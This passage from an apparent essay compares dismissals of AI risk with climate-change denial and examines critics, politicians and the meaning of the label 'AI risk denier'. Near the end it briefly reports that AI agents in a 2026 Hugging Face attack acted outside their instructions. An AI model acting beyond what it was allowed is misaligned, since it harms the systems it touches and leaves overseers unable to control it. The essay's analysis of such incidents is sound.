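These posts contain very little argument from uncertainty. Trump didn't say that scientists knew too little about AI or that better evidence was coming, and he named no finding that would change his mind. He did give one reason that belongs to the second premise, that slowing down would help China overtake the United States. Otherwise he claimed to know that the danger wasn't real, which is denial. He was inconsistent about this, since he also said that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

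### Climate skeptics on AI

Several writers who reject mainstream views of climate change have made similar arguments about AI. One of them, Eric Worrall, writes for Watts Up With That?, a website that has long disputed climate science. Three days before Trump's posts, Worrall (2026) wrote of the recent incidents in *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong*: "Hacking a weak computer system does not equal global doomsday." That is a fair warning against jumping from the Hugging Face attack to extinction, but it doesn't justify the title, since the danger could be real even if the attack is poor proof of it.

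The same week, Worrall (2026) argued in *UN Tries to Insert itself into Calls for AI Regulation* that established companies want red tape to keep out new ones, which he calls his drawbridge theory. Bode makes almost the same accusation from the opposite political direction. In October, another contributor to Watts Up With That? blamed much of the AI scare on effective altruism. Both articles are about the motives of the people giving the warning. Climate skeptics have often made a similar charge, that researchers exaggerate warming to win grants. In both cases, the reply is that someone has to look at the evidence.

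*Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), an earlier article in the magazine spiked, complained that mocking "Terminator AI hysteria" had become as bad for a person's career as questioning whether climate change was "existential". It did offer some evidence, namely that chatbots often invented facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Three years of progress have made that a much weaker reason to think AI can't become dangerous.

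People who were wrong about the climate can be right about AI. Their record is a reason to check their factual claims with extra care, but it doesn't count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who reached a skeptical conclusion by a different route. Trump has grouped people who worry about AI with climate scientists, but this doesn't support their case, because someone who calls everything inconvenient a hoax will sometimes be right by chance.

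*Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (2026), a guest post on Watts Up With That?, accuses governments of a double standard. It argues that they go beyond what scientists have found by exaggerating climate risk and dismissing AI risk, depending on their national interests. This claim is more interesting than Worrall's and is in tension with it, because it treats the dismissal of AI risk as a mistake.

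People who accept climate science make the charge too. *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026) contrasts the Paris Agreement and the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on climate with how little the world has done about AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI division, said in 2023 that countries had taken too long to respond to climate change, and added, "We can't afford the same delay with AI" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*).

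Treating two dangers differently is a double standard only if they are alike in the respects that matter. Hattiangadi and colleagues worry about the climate but dismiss the AI apocalypse. They are entitled to do so because the evidence that people are warming the planet is much stronger than the evidence for an AI apocalypse. A politician would be inconsistent if he rejected a carbon tax because the science was uncertain, then banned AI training on weaker science and at greater cost. Judging whether he had done this would require comparing the two policies as well as the two dangers.

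### What the word "denier" assumes

In September 2026 Futrelle announced in a headline that time had run out for "AI risk deniers". The phrase is forceful because of its use in the climate debate, where a "denier" is usually someone who refuses to accept what scientists have established. Calling a person a denier implies that the question is settled and that they ought to know it, though describing a claim as denial need not be an insult.

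Yampolskiy adapted his definition of AI risk denial from definitions of climate denial. It covers "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk", so it works only if such a consensus exists. Yampolskiy finds one among AI safety researchers and in open letters that thousands of people have signed, and he says that most AI researchers are the wrong experts because they don't specialise in safety. But people tend to go into AI safety because they are already worried, and only people who agree with a letter sign it. Studies of agreement among climate scientists, by contrast, counted specialists whether or not they thought people were causing climate change, and skeptics such as John Christy and Roy Spencer are climate scientists.

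Surveys of AI researchers in general have found real concern but wide disagreement, so there is no consensus to deny. Yampolskiy concedes much of this. He would call rejecting the risks of existing systems "denial", but he considers "skepticism" the reasonable word for doubts about superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such a system.

His definition also counts people who accept the science but fail to act on it. William Nierenberg and his 1983 committee would then be deniers, even though they accepted the warming and advised against hasty cuts. So would anyone today who thinks AI might be dangerous but wants better evidence before a halt. They may be wrong to wait, but telling them the danger is real doesn't answer them, because they already agree that it might be.

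The incidents of 2026 make the word "denial" easier to defend when it is used narrowly. Investigators have the agents' own messages from the Hugging Face attack, so someone who insists that AI agents never act outside their instructions is denying something that happened. Doubting that later agents will kill everyone is disagreement with a forecast, which many AI researchers also dispute.
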